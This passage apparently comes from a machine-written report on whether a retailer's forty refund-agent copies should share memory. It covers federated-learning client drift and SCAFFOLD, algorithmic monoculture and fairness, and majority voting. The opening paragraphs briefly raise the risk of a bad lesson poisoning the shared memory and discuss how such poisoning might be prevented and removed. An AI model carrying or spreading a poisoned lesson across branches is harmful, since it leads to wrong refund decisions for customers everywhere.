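Sharing also makes the whole fleet depend on the same few chance events. If all forty copies drew from a single two-ball urn instead of each having its own, the branches would no longer differ, but the standard deviation of the fleet's average approval rate would rise from 4.6 to 29 percentage points.

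A person could review lessons before they reach the shared memory, and the reference copy should stay outside that memory. Removing a bad lesson later is harder, because each branch may already have written notes influenced by it. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that one successful route is enough to prove an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place from which the bad influence could return.

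### How federated learning corrects for local pull

A similar problem occurs in federated learning. Usually, a server sends every site the same model, each site trains it for several steps on local data, and the server averages the results. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call the problem client drift. Every site starts from the same model, but each moves towards the model that best suits its own data.

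Averaging the sites' models doesn't fully correct for differences between sites. Suppose a model has a single number, whose best value is 0 at one site and 4 at the other. If errors at the second site count three times as much, the best shared value is 3. But if each site trains until it reaches its own best value, the average is 2. Smaller training steps reduce this error but slow training. Differences between sites can provably slow training by this method even when every site takes part in every round and the data contain no random noise.

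Their correction changes each local step to

y ← y − η(g − cᵢ + c)

Here y is the site's current model, η is the step size, and g is the direction computed from the local data. The term cᵢ estimates the site's usual direction, and c is the average over all sites. Subtracting cᵢ and adding c replaces the site's usual direction with the average one. In the example, when both sites are at the shared best value of 3, their local directions are +3 and −3, which average to zero, so the corrected step leaves both where they are. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) confirms that the ideal correction leads every site to the same best model.

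The retailer can't apply SCAFFOLD's correction directly to a refund agent, because the agent's weights are frozen and there is no way to subtract one set of notes from another. The nearest equivalent would be to measure how far the Leeds notes shift the agent's decisions on the shared probe set, then add worked examples that shift them back. No study in this report has tested this. It would also cancel useful local knowledge, because SCAFFOLD assumes that one model should serve every site. The retailer should therefore use it only for decisions it wants every branch to make the same way.

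### How alike should the copies be?

Making all the copies agree has its own drawback. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the usual concern about monoculture, in which many decision-makers depend on one algorithm and its failures affect them all together. The paper adds a theorem about two firms that hire from the same candidates, where each can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. Under certain conditions, both firms will choose the shared ranking even though they would hire better people on average if each used its own. Separate rankings do better in these cases because the second adds new information instead of repeating the first one's mistakes.

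The theorem doesn't carry over to refunds, because one branch's approval doesn't use up another's. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a different model that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But the risk of shared failure does apply to refunds, because a bad rule in a shared memory harms customers at all forty branches, rather than at only one as it would if each branch had its own memory.

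A related objection is that a shared system can reject the same people everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research by Bommasani and colleagues on systems that share components and reject the same individuals. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many.

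Refunds are different because the retailer has no fixed number to give out. If branches decide borderline claims independently and approve half of them, a customer who tries two branches succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 50% if the branches always agree. Independent decisions therefore give refused customers another chance, but only if they have time to try a second branch. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that wealthier job applicants can often afford to apply to more firms. They also argue that discrimination is easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm makes the decisions.

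The argument for consistency is that people judged by the same criteria should be treated the same way. Two customers might return the same model of toaster after the same delay and for the same reason. If the Leeds site refunds one and the Bristol site refuses the other because of what earlier customers happened to say, head office cannot give the Bristol customer a reason based on the criteria.

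The idea that chance can be fair does not justify treating the two customers differently. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of it. That view concerns goods that not everyone can have, but the retailer can treat both customers alike. Separate memories also don't give them equal chances, because a customer who lives near the stricter branch faces the worse odds every time.

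The retailer could keep some diversity among its agents and still treat customers the same at every branch. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one, although they doubt whether this is always practical. For example, five copies with separate memories could vote on each claim, and every branch could follow the majority. If each copy were wrong on 20% of claims and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 6%. Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Five decisions also take more computation than one, so the retailer might save the vote for the borderline claims on which the copies tend to disagree.
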